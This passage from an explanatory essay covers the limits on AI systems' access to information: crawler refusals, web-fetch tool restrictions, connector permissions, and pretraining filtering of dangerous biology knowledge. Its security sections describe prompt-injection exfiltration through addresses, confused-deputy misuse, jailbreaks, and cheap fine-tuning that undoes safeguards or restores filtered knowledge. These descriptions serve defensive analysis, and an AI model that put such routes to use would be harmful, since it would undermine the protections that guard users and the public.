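Popular sites refuse crawlers more often, so the difference between the first two rows doesn't show growth. In 2025, a quarter of the top thousand already disallowed GPTBot. The results also depend on how researchers count. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it treated 715 sites that refused to send their robots.txt file as blocking every crawler. Under the standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no restrictions, so AnswerIndex corrected the figure to 16.8%.

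Refusals are most common among the news outlets with the most reliable reporting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, a widely used corpus made from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Refusals may have contributed to this fall, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes in what the crawler collected. Another measure of quality improved, as the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

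### Paywalls, blocks and payment

Some site owners enforce their preferences by requiring a login, so the server sends a page only to visitors who have signed in. Many paywalls work the same way, but others send the full article to every visitor and hide it in the browser. A program that reads the underlying file could get the text of such an article without a subscription, though it would not have permission to.

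A site can also refuse requests from programs it recognises as bots, but many don't. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports a test in which 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, so it has an interest in such results.

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, lets its customers control AI bots' access to their sites. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and fewer than 1% block search. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both purposes, which complicates the choice. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would block these crawlers on any site that had chosen to block training, which could have removed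 the site from Google's results.

Cloudflare dropped that plan. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting that lets crawlers from Google, Apple and Microsoft in for search and adds a request to robots.txt not to train on the pages. Cloudflare blocks other training crawlers outright. The three companies still receive the text, so the site owner has to trust them to honour the request, and Microsoft doesn't plan to support it until early 2027.

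Publishers have a commercial reason to refuse AI systems access. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. The participants clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

Some publishers now refuse every bot they haven't approved. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that Dow Jones, the newspaper's publisher, adopted this policy in May 2026. Its list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers also disallow all unapproved bots in their robots.txt files. People Inc., a magazine publisher,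 uses technical measures to enforce its refusals, and has increased the number of bots it blocks from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Because of these agreements, two assistants with equally good models can have access to different newspapers. The agreements also favour publishers and developers large enough to negotiate, and a regional newspaper is unlikely to be offered one.

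Automatic payment could help smaller sites. *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026) describes two systems that Cloudflare was testing in October 2026. One charges an AI agent for each request. The other was introduced in Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026). AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare handles the payment. Under this second system, the publisher's income depends on the AI companies reporting their use accurately.

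### What the developer allows

Even if the newspaper allows AI fetches, the software around the model can refuse to send the request. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that developers can add to Claude for reading web pages and PDFs. The tool's rules show what a developer gains and loses by restricting access.

The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, from another tool that the developer runs, or from an earlier search or fetch. This stops Claude from sending private data to an attacker's server by putting the data in an address. But it also means Claude can't open the fishing museum's history page by guessing that it is at the museum's address followed by "/history", or get the next page of an archive by changing a 3 to a 4 in the address. It needs a search result or a link that contains the full address.

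Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, considers the ban on web addresses invented by Claude to be the most protective part of this rule, but sees a weakness in trusting addresses in user messages. Many applications paste emails or documents into the user's message, so an address there may come from a stranger.

The tool also rejects addresses longer than 250 characters. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but a short address has less room for hidden data. Some database searches produce longer addresses, so Claude can't open their results.

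A developer can also set a maximum length for the fetched text. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a long page of documentation about 25,000. A limit prevents one page from filling the context and running up costs, but the tool cuts off everything past it, even if the answer is there. rhyannonjoy's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes a test in which a limit of 5,000 tokens cut a page off in its navigation links, before the main text began. According to a newer version of Anthropic's documentation, the limit doesn't apply to PDFs, and a 500-kilobyte research paper can take up about 125,000 tokens.

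The strictest option is a list of allowed domains. If the list contains only the museum's site, Claude can't open a malicious page elsewhere, but it can't open the newspaper article either. Willison calls the list a much stronger protection than the address rule, as long as no site on it can pass data to an attacker, which is hard to guarantee. A developer can instead list blocked domains, which leaves most of the web open but protects only against sites the developer knows about. Either kind of list can fail if an attacker registers a lookalike address, such as one with a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin letter.

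According to the newer documentation, the tool also does not open pages that robots.txt disallows, addresses on private networks, or anything an organisation's settings exclude. Its handling of robots.txt differs from what Southern reports about ChatGPT, so a newspaper's robots.txt file may keep out one assistant but not the other.

The tool can't fully read some pages because it doesn't run JavaScript, the code many sites use to load their text after the page opens. When rhyannonjoy fetched a tutorial built this way, the tool returned the title, a notice and a menu label, but none of the instructions.

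### Connectors and inherited permissions

A connector links an assistant to private sources, such as a mailbox, a calendar or a company's files, in addition to public pages. To set one up, the user usually signs in to the service and approves a list of permissions, such as reading files but not deleting them. The service then gives the assistant's software a digital key that allows only those actions, so the software never needs the user's password.

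Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for giving models a catalogue of tools. Each data source is connected through a program called an MCP server, which offers the model functions such as "search files" and carries out the model's requests. A shared standard cuts the software needed to connect 10 assistants to 20 sources from a possible 200 separate pieces to about 30, one for each assistant and each source.

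The protocol standardises the requests, but it doesn't determine which files an employee may read. The company's file store already lists the permitted readers for each file, so most workplace assistants inherit the permissions of the person asking. The alternative is to give the assistant access to everything and instruct the model not to reveal restricted files. An employee might then get the model to reveal a file that they couldn't open themselves. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into misusing permissions that the person tricking it lacks.

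Inherited permissions work best when the software applies them before any text reaches the model. The search index stores a list of permitted readers with each passage. When an employee asks a question, the software removes the passages that person can't open, ranks the rest and places the best ones in the context. The software also has to keep the lists current. If it updates them once a night, an employee who loses access to a folder at noon may keep getting answers from it until the next morning.

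Suppose three employees of the trust that runs the fishing museum ask the same assistant, "What is planned for the museum next year?"

| Employee | Files the employee can open | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | Events calendar | A boat-building exhibition opens in May. |
| Finance manager | Events calendar and budget | The exhibition opens in May, and the museum's budget falls by 30%. |
| Director | Events calendar, budget and board minutes | The exhibition opens in May, the budget falls by 30%, and the board plans to close the museum in October. |

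The guide's answer matches the calendar but leaves out the most important fact. The assistant can't warn the guide about the omission, because the software removed the minutes before they reached the model. Even a warning that some files were off limits could start a rumour.

Now suppose someone saves the minutes in a folder that all staff can open. The guide has always had permission to read that folder, but would previously have had to know about it or search for the right words. With the assistant, an ordinary question about next year can bring up the planned closure. The files were already shared too widely, and the assistant has made them easy to find without anyone bypassing any controls. The trust can correct the permissions, which may mean reviewing years of old folders, or it can keep whole folders out of the assistant's index, which also excludes the harmless files in them.

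### Least privilege

The usual principle for deciding which sources a deployed system may open is least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires.

An assistant that inherits its user's permissions can have more access than a task requires. To book a meeting room for a director, it needs only the calendar, but it may also be able to open the board minutes and send email. A mistake, or an instruction hidden in someone's invitation, could then expose the minutes. Limiting the assistant to the calendar would prevent this.

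The main argument against least privilege is that it makes an assistant less useful, because no one can predict exactly which sources a task will need. Suppose a report draws on five sources, and there is a 90% chance that the assistant can open each one. If the chances are independent, the assistant can open all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It could ask for access when it needs more, but people who get many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

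The argument for wide access is stronger for reading than for acting. An assistant that answers questions benefits from access to many ordinary files, but few questions require it to delete a file or email someone outside the company. The trust could let the assistant read the calendar and the exhibition plans at any time, but require the director's approval before it opens board minutes or sends a message. It could then cancel the extra access when the task is done. The director would have to approve some requests, but could easily recognise a mistake, such as a request to open the minutes when the assistant is booking a room.

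## Does an AI system have access to all the information in the world?

Even an AI system allowed to open every source could find only the information those sources contain. Some leaders of AI companies have spoken as if existing sources contained everything people know and AI had already absorbed them.

In an interview on X on 8 January 2025, xAI founder Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge". News outlets transcribed the words around that phrase differently. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) gives "The cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training", while *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (PetaPixel, 2025) gives "We've now exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". Nairametrics (2025) also quotes him as saying, more specifically, that AI had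 run out of "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos".

Other executives have made similar remarks. *AI's Incomplete Knowledge Base* (Gleeson) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who announced in 2023 that the chatbot Bard would combine "the breadth of the world's knowledge" with Google's language models. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who described the industry as building "a brain for the world".

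These remarks are weaker in context. Musk was explaining why developers were turning to synthetic data, and Altman was describing something unfinished.

Taken literally, the claim that AI has access to all the information in the world is hopeless. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording just whether each molecule is in the left or right half of its bottle would take one bit per molecule, enough to fill 3 billion one-terabyte drives. A fairer version counts only what people know, and rests on four premises:

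1. People have recorded what they know.
2. The records are digital and online.
3. Developers have collected what is online, or their systems can fetch it.
4. A system can use this material when a question calls for it.

The conclusion depends on all four. A fact lost at any stage won't appear in the answer unless the system can infer it from something else.

### Knowledge that no one has recorded

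Most of what people say leaves no record. If 8 billion people each speak 10,000 words a day, they produce about 107 trillion tokens daily. Three days of speech would exceed 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's central estimate of all the public text usable for training. Most of this talk is of no use to anyone else, so its volume is a poor measure of how much knowledge is missing.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi's explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its details without attending to them, so a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

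Polanyi considered two objections. Researchers can film a skill and identify its movements, but a learner who has practised each movement separately must still discover how to coordinate them. Teachers can also pass a skill on, but the pupil has to learn by trying what their instructions leave out. Medical students, for example, can read a disease's symptoms in a textbook but still need bedside practice to recognise it.

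Recognising faces works in a similar way. According to Polanyi, any description of a person fits millions of others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold, Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only from a film of him walking.

The film suggests a limit to the argument, because it preserved something that words and photographs had not. A model may still be able to learn from a recording what no one can put into words. Suppose a retired boatbuilder who volunteers at the fishing museum can tap a plank and hear whether it is rotten, but can't describe the difference in sound. With recordings of a few thousand taps, and a note of which planks were rotten, a developer could probably train a model to do the same. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI already extracts tacit skills from transcripts, eye-tracking and data from vehicle fleets.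 But someone has to make the recordings, and in the boatbuilder's case no one has.

Other knowledge is easy to state but scattered among many people. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) used this point to argue against central economic planning. Hayek's examples include a machine that stands idle part of the day, surplus stock in a warehouse, and a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Such facts may be out of date within days. Statistics also omit them, because statisticians have to group together items that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

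Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that companies now collect a lot of this information automatically. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find such patterns in its sales data. In their economic model, if local managers can't pass on what they know, output is higher when they own the shop and its equipment. If AI makes that knowledge transferable, central ownership does better when the gains from coordination are large enough. The model assumes that AI can transfer the knowledge, so it can't show how much local knowledge AI will capture. A till records every purchase, but not the customer who left because the shelf was empty. An AI system can use even the purchases Walmart records only if Walmart connects it to that data.

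Languages with little writing are another gap. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use, but estimates of how many are unwritten vary widely. Omniglot, an online guide to writing systems, cites an Ethnologue count of 4,065 languages with a written form, which would leave about 43% without one. *Speech-to-Speech Translation For A Real-world Unwritten Language* (2022) also puts the share above 40%. But Omniglot also cites the database ScriptSource, which lists only 917 languages as unwritten, or about 13%. Much of the difference may come from languages whose written use no one has documented. Even where a written form exists, few speakers may use it.

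Some knowledge exists mainly in such languages. *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement* cites an estimate that three quarters of medicinal plant uses are known in only one language, often a threatened one. *The forest of knowledge under global change* analysed 76,390 reports about native plants in the Amazon and traced 57% of them to 156 Indigenous languages, 56% of which are threatened. These reports come from published literature, so they can't show how many uses researchers never recorded.

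*Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* tested students and found that their skill in their Indigenous language closely predicted how many local birds and plant uses they knew. Most of the local names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, a language shared across the country. The correlation alone doesn't prove that losing the language causes the loss of knowledge, since students who hunt, for example, may get more practice at both.

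Information that was never written down can still exist as audio. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) argues that languages that are mainly spoken often have substantial audio recordings. Most speech translation systems can't use these recordings because they first convert speech into text. Researchers have built systems that skip this step, including the 2022 study's system for Hokkien, a language with no widely used standard script. Better software could therefore recover some of what text-based systems miss, but only from recorded speech.

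### Records that are not online

Many written records are also out of reach, some because they are in scripts that computers handle badly. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) examined 300 writing systems and found that 118 are missing from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character so that computers can store text. Only 29 had full support, which also required keyboards, machine translation, software that reads text from images, and a place in models' vocabularies. Many of the 300 systems are no longer in everyday use, so the result applies more to historical texts than to what people write today. People can still post a photograph of such a text online, but an ordinary search can't match its words.

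Widely spoken languages can also have little presence online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) contrasts Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little online material, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and far more material than that number would suggest. The paper classifies 27% of 7,613 languages, or roughly 2,000, as "Invisible Giants", which it describes as having millions of speakers but almost no digital presence.

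That description can't be right. Ethnologue reports that 23 languages account for more than half of the world's population, which leaves about 4 billion people for all the others. If 2,000 languages had 2 million speakers each, there would be almost no one left to speak the other 5,000. The error comes from the definition of an Invisible Giant, which is a language above the median for vitality, a score based on its number of speakers and its social standing, and below the median for online presence. The median language is small, so a language can have above-median vitality with far fewer than a million speakers. The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic is better evidence of the problem than the headline figure.

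A Google engineer estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million distinct books. By 2019, Google had scanned more than 40 million, less than a third of that total, in one of the largest scanning projects in history. Other libraries and companies have digital copies of some of the rest. Google shows the public only short extracts, or nothing, from most scanned books still in copyright.

Archives still have much to put online. The US National Archives holds more than 13 billion pages of paper records. Its strategic plan for 2022–2026 set a target of putting 500 million pages online, less than 4% of the total.

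Aeon's *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* (2025) warns that this imbalance could become entrenched as people come to rely on chatbots to learn about the world. It cites a study in which around half of ChatGPT queries were requests for practical guidance or information. If visitors ask a chatbot about old boats instead of asking the boatbuilder, the boatbuilder's knowledge has fewer chances to spread.

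Private records are mostly digital already but not open to the public. *What are the current limitations of generative AI tools?*, a guide from librarians in Britain's National Health Service, lists paywalled, login-only and sensitive data among the material missing from training. No reliable figure exists for the total amount of private text, but WhatsApp alone reported in 2020 that its users sent about 100 billion messages a day. If an average message has ten tokens, those users would take 300 days to write as much text as Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text. Messages between people are encrypted in transit, so WhatsApp itself can't normally read them.

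The loss is again smaller than the volume suggests, because many messages contain little more than "on my way". Medical records, laboratory notebooks and company accounts are also private, but they are more informative.

### From the web to an answer

The evidence in earlier sections counts against the other two premises. Premise 3 fails because Common Crawl visits only a fraction of the web's known hosts, and more than half of the most reliable news outlets refuse OpenAI's training crawler. The largest training corpora with published sizes are also far smaller than Epoch AI's central estimate, so the public evidence doesn't support Musk's claim even for online text.

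Premise 4 fails because models don't retain everything they train on and searches miss relevant documents.

Better crawlers, larger models and licensing deals could narrow these gaps, and scanning could narrow the gap in premise 2, but none of them helps with knowledge that people never recorded.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a museum's first curator ate lunch alone on opening day in 1931, and no one recorded the meal. The curator knew what it was, but no source contains the answer now. Old menus and fish prices might make herring the best guess. An AI system with every document in the world could still only guess, and no one could check whether it was right.

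Suppose a court has sealed the file on a dispute over the museum's land, and only a few people may read it. An AI system might guess the contents correctly from public facts about the dispute, but neither the system nor its user can tell whether the guess is correct until someone opens the file. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks what, if anything, justifies people in basing beliefs on AI outputs. In this case, the justification would have to come from the public evidence, which may support several versions of events.

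An AI system can't access information that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's price of tin. Hayek used tin to explain how prices carry scattered information. When a mine closes, the price rises and buyers use less tin, although most of them never learn about the mine. An AI system that reads today's price therefore gets a summary of facts it has no access to, but next week's price will also reflect events that haven't happened.

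A price forecast can become wrong because people act on it. If tin costs $100 today and everyone becomes sure that it will cost $110 next week, traders will buy it now and push today's price towards $110, so most of the predicted rise will happen early. An AI system may forecast better if it has information or methods that other traders lack, but its forecast is still a range of likely prices.

In the fourth case, public data does determine the answer. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short string that looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits. Computing the string takes a fraction of a second, but no one knows a practical way to recover the input from it.

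Suppose someone picks a random 128-bit number and publishes its 256-bit hash. There are 2¹²⁸ possible numbers and 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the chance that another 128-bit number has the same hash is about 1 in 2¹²⁸. The hash therefore almost certainly identifies the number. But finding the number by trial and error would take 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. At 10²¹ guesses a second, roughly the rate of the entire Bitcoin network in 2025, the search would take about 5 billion years.

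No one has proved that a shortcut is impossible, so this case depends on the methods people have now. It also depends on the input being random. If the museum published the hash of its opening year, anyone could try every year since 1800 and find the answer almost instantly.

### Inference beyond the records

Someone defending the original claim could reply that a system doesn't need a record of every fact because it can work out many of them. Suppose no surviving document gives the museum's opening year, but a 1956 newspaper mentions its 25th anniversary. The system can subtract 25 from 1956 to get 1931.

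A much more impressive example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

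No library contained this proof before 2026, but finding it required no new observations. The hypothesis already followed from axioms that any mathematics student can look up, and only the steps from the axioms to the hypothesis were missing. Barolo describes a model's knowledge as bounded by its training data. For mathematics, that is true only if the data counts as containing everything that follows from it, including results no one has found yet.

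Publicly available information fixed the answer for both the Riemann hypothesis and the hash. The difference is that Alpöge and Claude found a feasible route to the proof. Deduction also has limits within mathematics, where the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

Deduction can't settle facts that its premises leave open. For those, a reasoner has to infer the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his story *That Alien Message* (2008) that an ideal reasoner could get much further this way than people expect. An unusually intelligent humanity in the story learns a lot about another universe from a few pictures sent at long intervals. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity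 as a hypothesis by the third frame.

An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. The basic equations of physics can be written in far fewer bits, so one frame could in principle hold enough evidence to identify them.

But most of those bits describe grass, sky and camera noise rather than gravity. If the apple is at heights y₁, y₂ and y₃ in three frames, each separated by a time t, then

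acceleration = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / t²

The apple's position in three frames gives a single estimate of its acceleration. Testing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame. The frames also can't distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory. For an apple that falls one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by less than a billionth of a metre, while one pixel might cover a millimetre.

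Yudkowsky's claim allows for this, because he says only that general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, not necessarily the favourite. Thinking of a theory is different from establishing it, and physicists accepted general relativity after comparing it with observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing near the Sun.

Limited computing power is another obstacle. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit programs, and testing each one as a theory of the apple would work no better than guessing the input to the hash. A real system has to search selectively, so it may overlook the right theory.

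Even perfect knowledge of physical laws wouldn't reveal when the museum opened, because the same laws would allow it to open in 1931 or 1948. The humans in Yudkowsky's story also go beyond inference, by persuading the beings who sent the pictures to give them internet access.

Current AI combines inference with large amounts of observation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite protein structure prediction as an example of knowledge that AI generates and no person could work out by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein that no laboratory has examined. It learned to do so from the shapes of many thousands of other proteins, which researchers had measured over decades.

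### What needs a new observation

Information theory makes the limit exact. Let X be the fact in question, Y all the available records, and Z anything a system computes from those records. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However clever the computation, its output can't contain more information about X than the records did.

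For example, picking the museum's opening year out of 512 equally likely ones takes 9 bits. If the records narrow the choice to eight equally likely years, they have supplied 6 bits, and 3 are still missing. The system can get those 3 bits from a photograph of the date above the door, but not from more reasoning.

The inequality is consistent with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation reasoning takes. Everything that follows from the axioms counts as already available, and the secret number counts as revealed by its hash. A question can therefore remain unanswered because the records don't contain enough information or because no one can do the necessary computation.

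| Question | Do the available records settle it? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Nothing, since November 2026 |
| When did the museum open, given the 1956 article? | Yes | Nothing |
| Which random number has this hash? | Almost certainly | A feasible computation |
| What does the sealed file contain? | Not without the file | Permission to open it |
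| What will tin cost next week? | No | Events that haven't happened |
| What did the curator eat in 1931? | No | A record that no one made |

A system can sometimes get a new observation by asking a person, reading a sensor or running an experiment. A system that is better at inference needs fewer observations, because it can choose the most informative ones, but it can't always get them sooner. For example, doctors have to wait five years to learn how patients are doing five years after an operation.

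### Weaker claims that survive

The claim that AI has access to all the world's information is false, but several weaker claims are true. A leading model can answer questions on more subjects than any person can. Fortune (2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, and MIT Sloan reports a similar remark that put the figure at a thousand. These figures are rhetorical, since there is no agreed way to count everything a person knows.

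Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 3 billion words, or 4 billion tokens, in 70 years. A training corpus of 36 trillion tokens is roughly 9,000 times as large. A model trained on it loses most of the wording and many of the rare facts, but it can still answer questions about law, chemistry and medieval history in the same conversation.

A model can know about more subjects than a person does and still not know everything that person knows. A boatbuilder who knows nothing about medieval history may still know things about planks, neighbours and the local harbour that no model has been able to learn.

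MIT Sloan also quotes Hinton's remark that whenever one copy of a model learns something, "all the others know it". This is true when a developer updates the parameters and distributes the new version, but if the boatbuilder explains a repair to a chatbot in an ordinary conversation, other users' chatbots don't normally learn it.

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, has made a claim similar to Musk's but more defensible. PetaPixel quotes him as saying that AI has reached "peak data". Developers could run short of new, high-quality public text while much of what people know remains uncollected.

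A system with a search tool can also find most public facts that have enough clues online, as scores above 90% on BrowseComp suggest. A connector lets it answer questions from private files that no search engine covers.

Bender and Shah conclude in *All-knowing machines are a fantasy* that language models are unsuitable as sources of knowledge. They were writing about early versions of ChatGPT, and incompleteness alone doesn't support that conclusion, since encyclopedias and libraries are incomplete too. A better objection is that a model may invent an answer where an encyclopedia would have no entry. A user can reduce that risk by asking for a source and opening it, which works for published facts, such as a museum's founding year, but not for unrecorded ones, such as what its curator ate for lunch.

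## Withholding information that could be misused

Most gaps in what an AI system knows are accidental, but developers create some on purpose by removing text that could help someone cause serious harm. Much of this text is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or help an attacker design a deadly pathogen. Similarly, knowledge of a flaw in a program lets engineers fix it and criminals exploit it.

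### Why developers filter training text

More commonly, developers let a model learn dual-use information and then train it to refuse harmful requests. Companies that run models on their own servers can also screen requests and answers with separate classifiers. Neither measure removes the information from the model's parameters, so a user may still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safety training.

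Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifiers and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that fine-tuning can undo existing protections within several hundred steps, each a single adjustment of the model's parameters.

A jailbreak can't extract information that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the nonprofit EleutherAI, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses.

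The argument for filtering is stronger for knowledge than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but a model can insult someone without knowing such facts.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

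O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training models from scratch, with and without text on biology related to biological threats. To filter the text, a program first searched every document for terms from a list that another model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents passed this check and went straight into the corpus. A small classifier then read the rest and removed those it judged to be about the sensitive topics rather than ordinary biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

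Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged: 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of a smaller corpus used in the last stage of training. A milder version used the classifier in the last stage and removed 5.0% of that corpus, keeping nearly half of the documents that the keyword search alone would have removed.

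The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model judged each answer separately and never saw the options together.

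The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they judged each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles how a finished model processes harmful text. Filtering caused no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information by retraining them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the sensitive text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best protections added after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions.

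The attack still used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect collecting suitable text to be harder, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. An attacker who already had the text wouldn't face that cost.

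Filtering out sensitive documents helped more than adding false information. The team had a model rewrite the documents with errors and trained on the rewritten versions, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

### Filtered models can still read

The experiment also included 1,000 questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers. Filtered models did well when the relevant summary was in their context.

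A developer who filters the training corpus but gives the model a search tool has therefore closed only one of two routes. Suppose m is the chance that a model can state a fact from memory and s is the chance that it can find the fact by searching. If the two are independent, then

chance of supplying the fact = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s)

If a model has a 60% chance of recalling a fact from training and an independent 90% chance of finding it by searching, it has a 96% chance of obtaining the fact in at least one of these ways. Filtering the fact perfectly out of the training data lowers that chance only to 90%. If the fact is hard to find and searches have only a 10% chance of success, the same filter lowers the total from 64% to 10%. Filtering is therefore most useful for information that searches rarely find, and a developer can't judge what a filter achieves without knowing what the system can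 search.

A company that runs its own model can control both what the model learns in training and what it can search. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could keep dual-use information out of the parameters and put it in a database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides what it can search. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the biology summaries, but no defence in the experiment withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

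### Filtering in larger models

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering lowered a medium-sized model's score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

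(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects showed no significant drop. However, the unfiltered model had limited knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models. Choosing a filter was also difficult. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents didn't help when the team added it as a second check on real training text, and the harmful-knowledge score rose slightly.

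Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied the effect of model size directly by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical content from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons to test. Their best method hid only the medical tokens rather than dropping whole documents, so a news story could lose a sentence about a disease and keep the rest.

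The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein models, which learn from sequences of protein building blocks instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Retraining restored the missing ability for less than $80, even in the largest model. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so the exact trend is uncertain.

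Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a filter harder to undo by also training against the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method took one step in the opposite direction on medical text. In simplified form:

ordinary step: new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

suppression step: new parameters = old parameters + c × η × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the penalty for wrong predictions rises fastest. η sets the step size, and c makes the suppression steps three to five times larger. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text were needed to retrain each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

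| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
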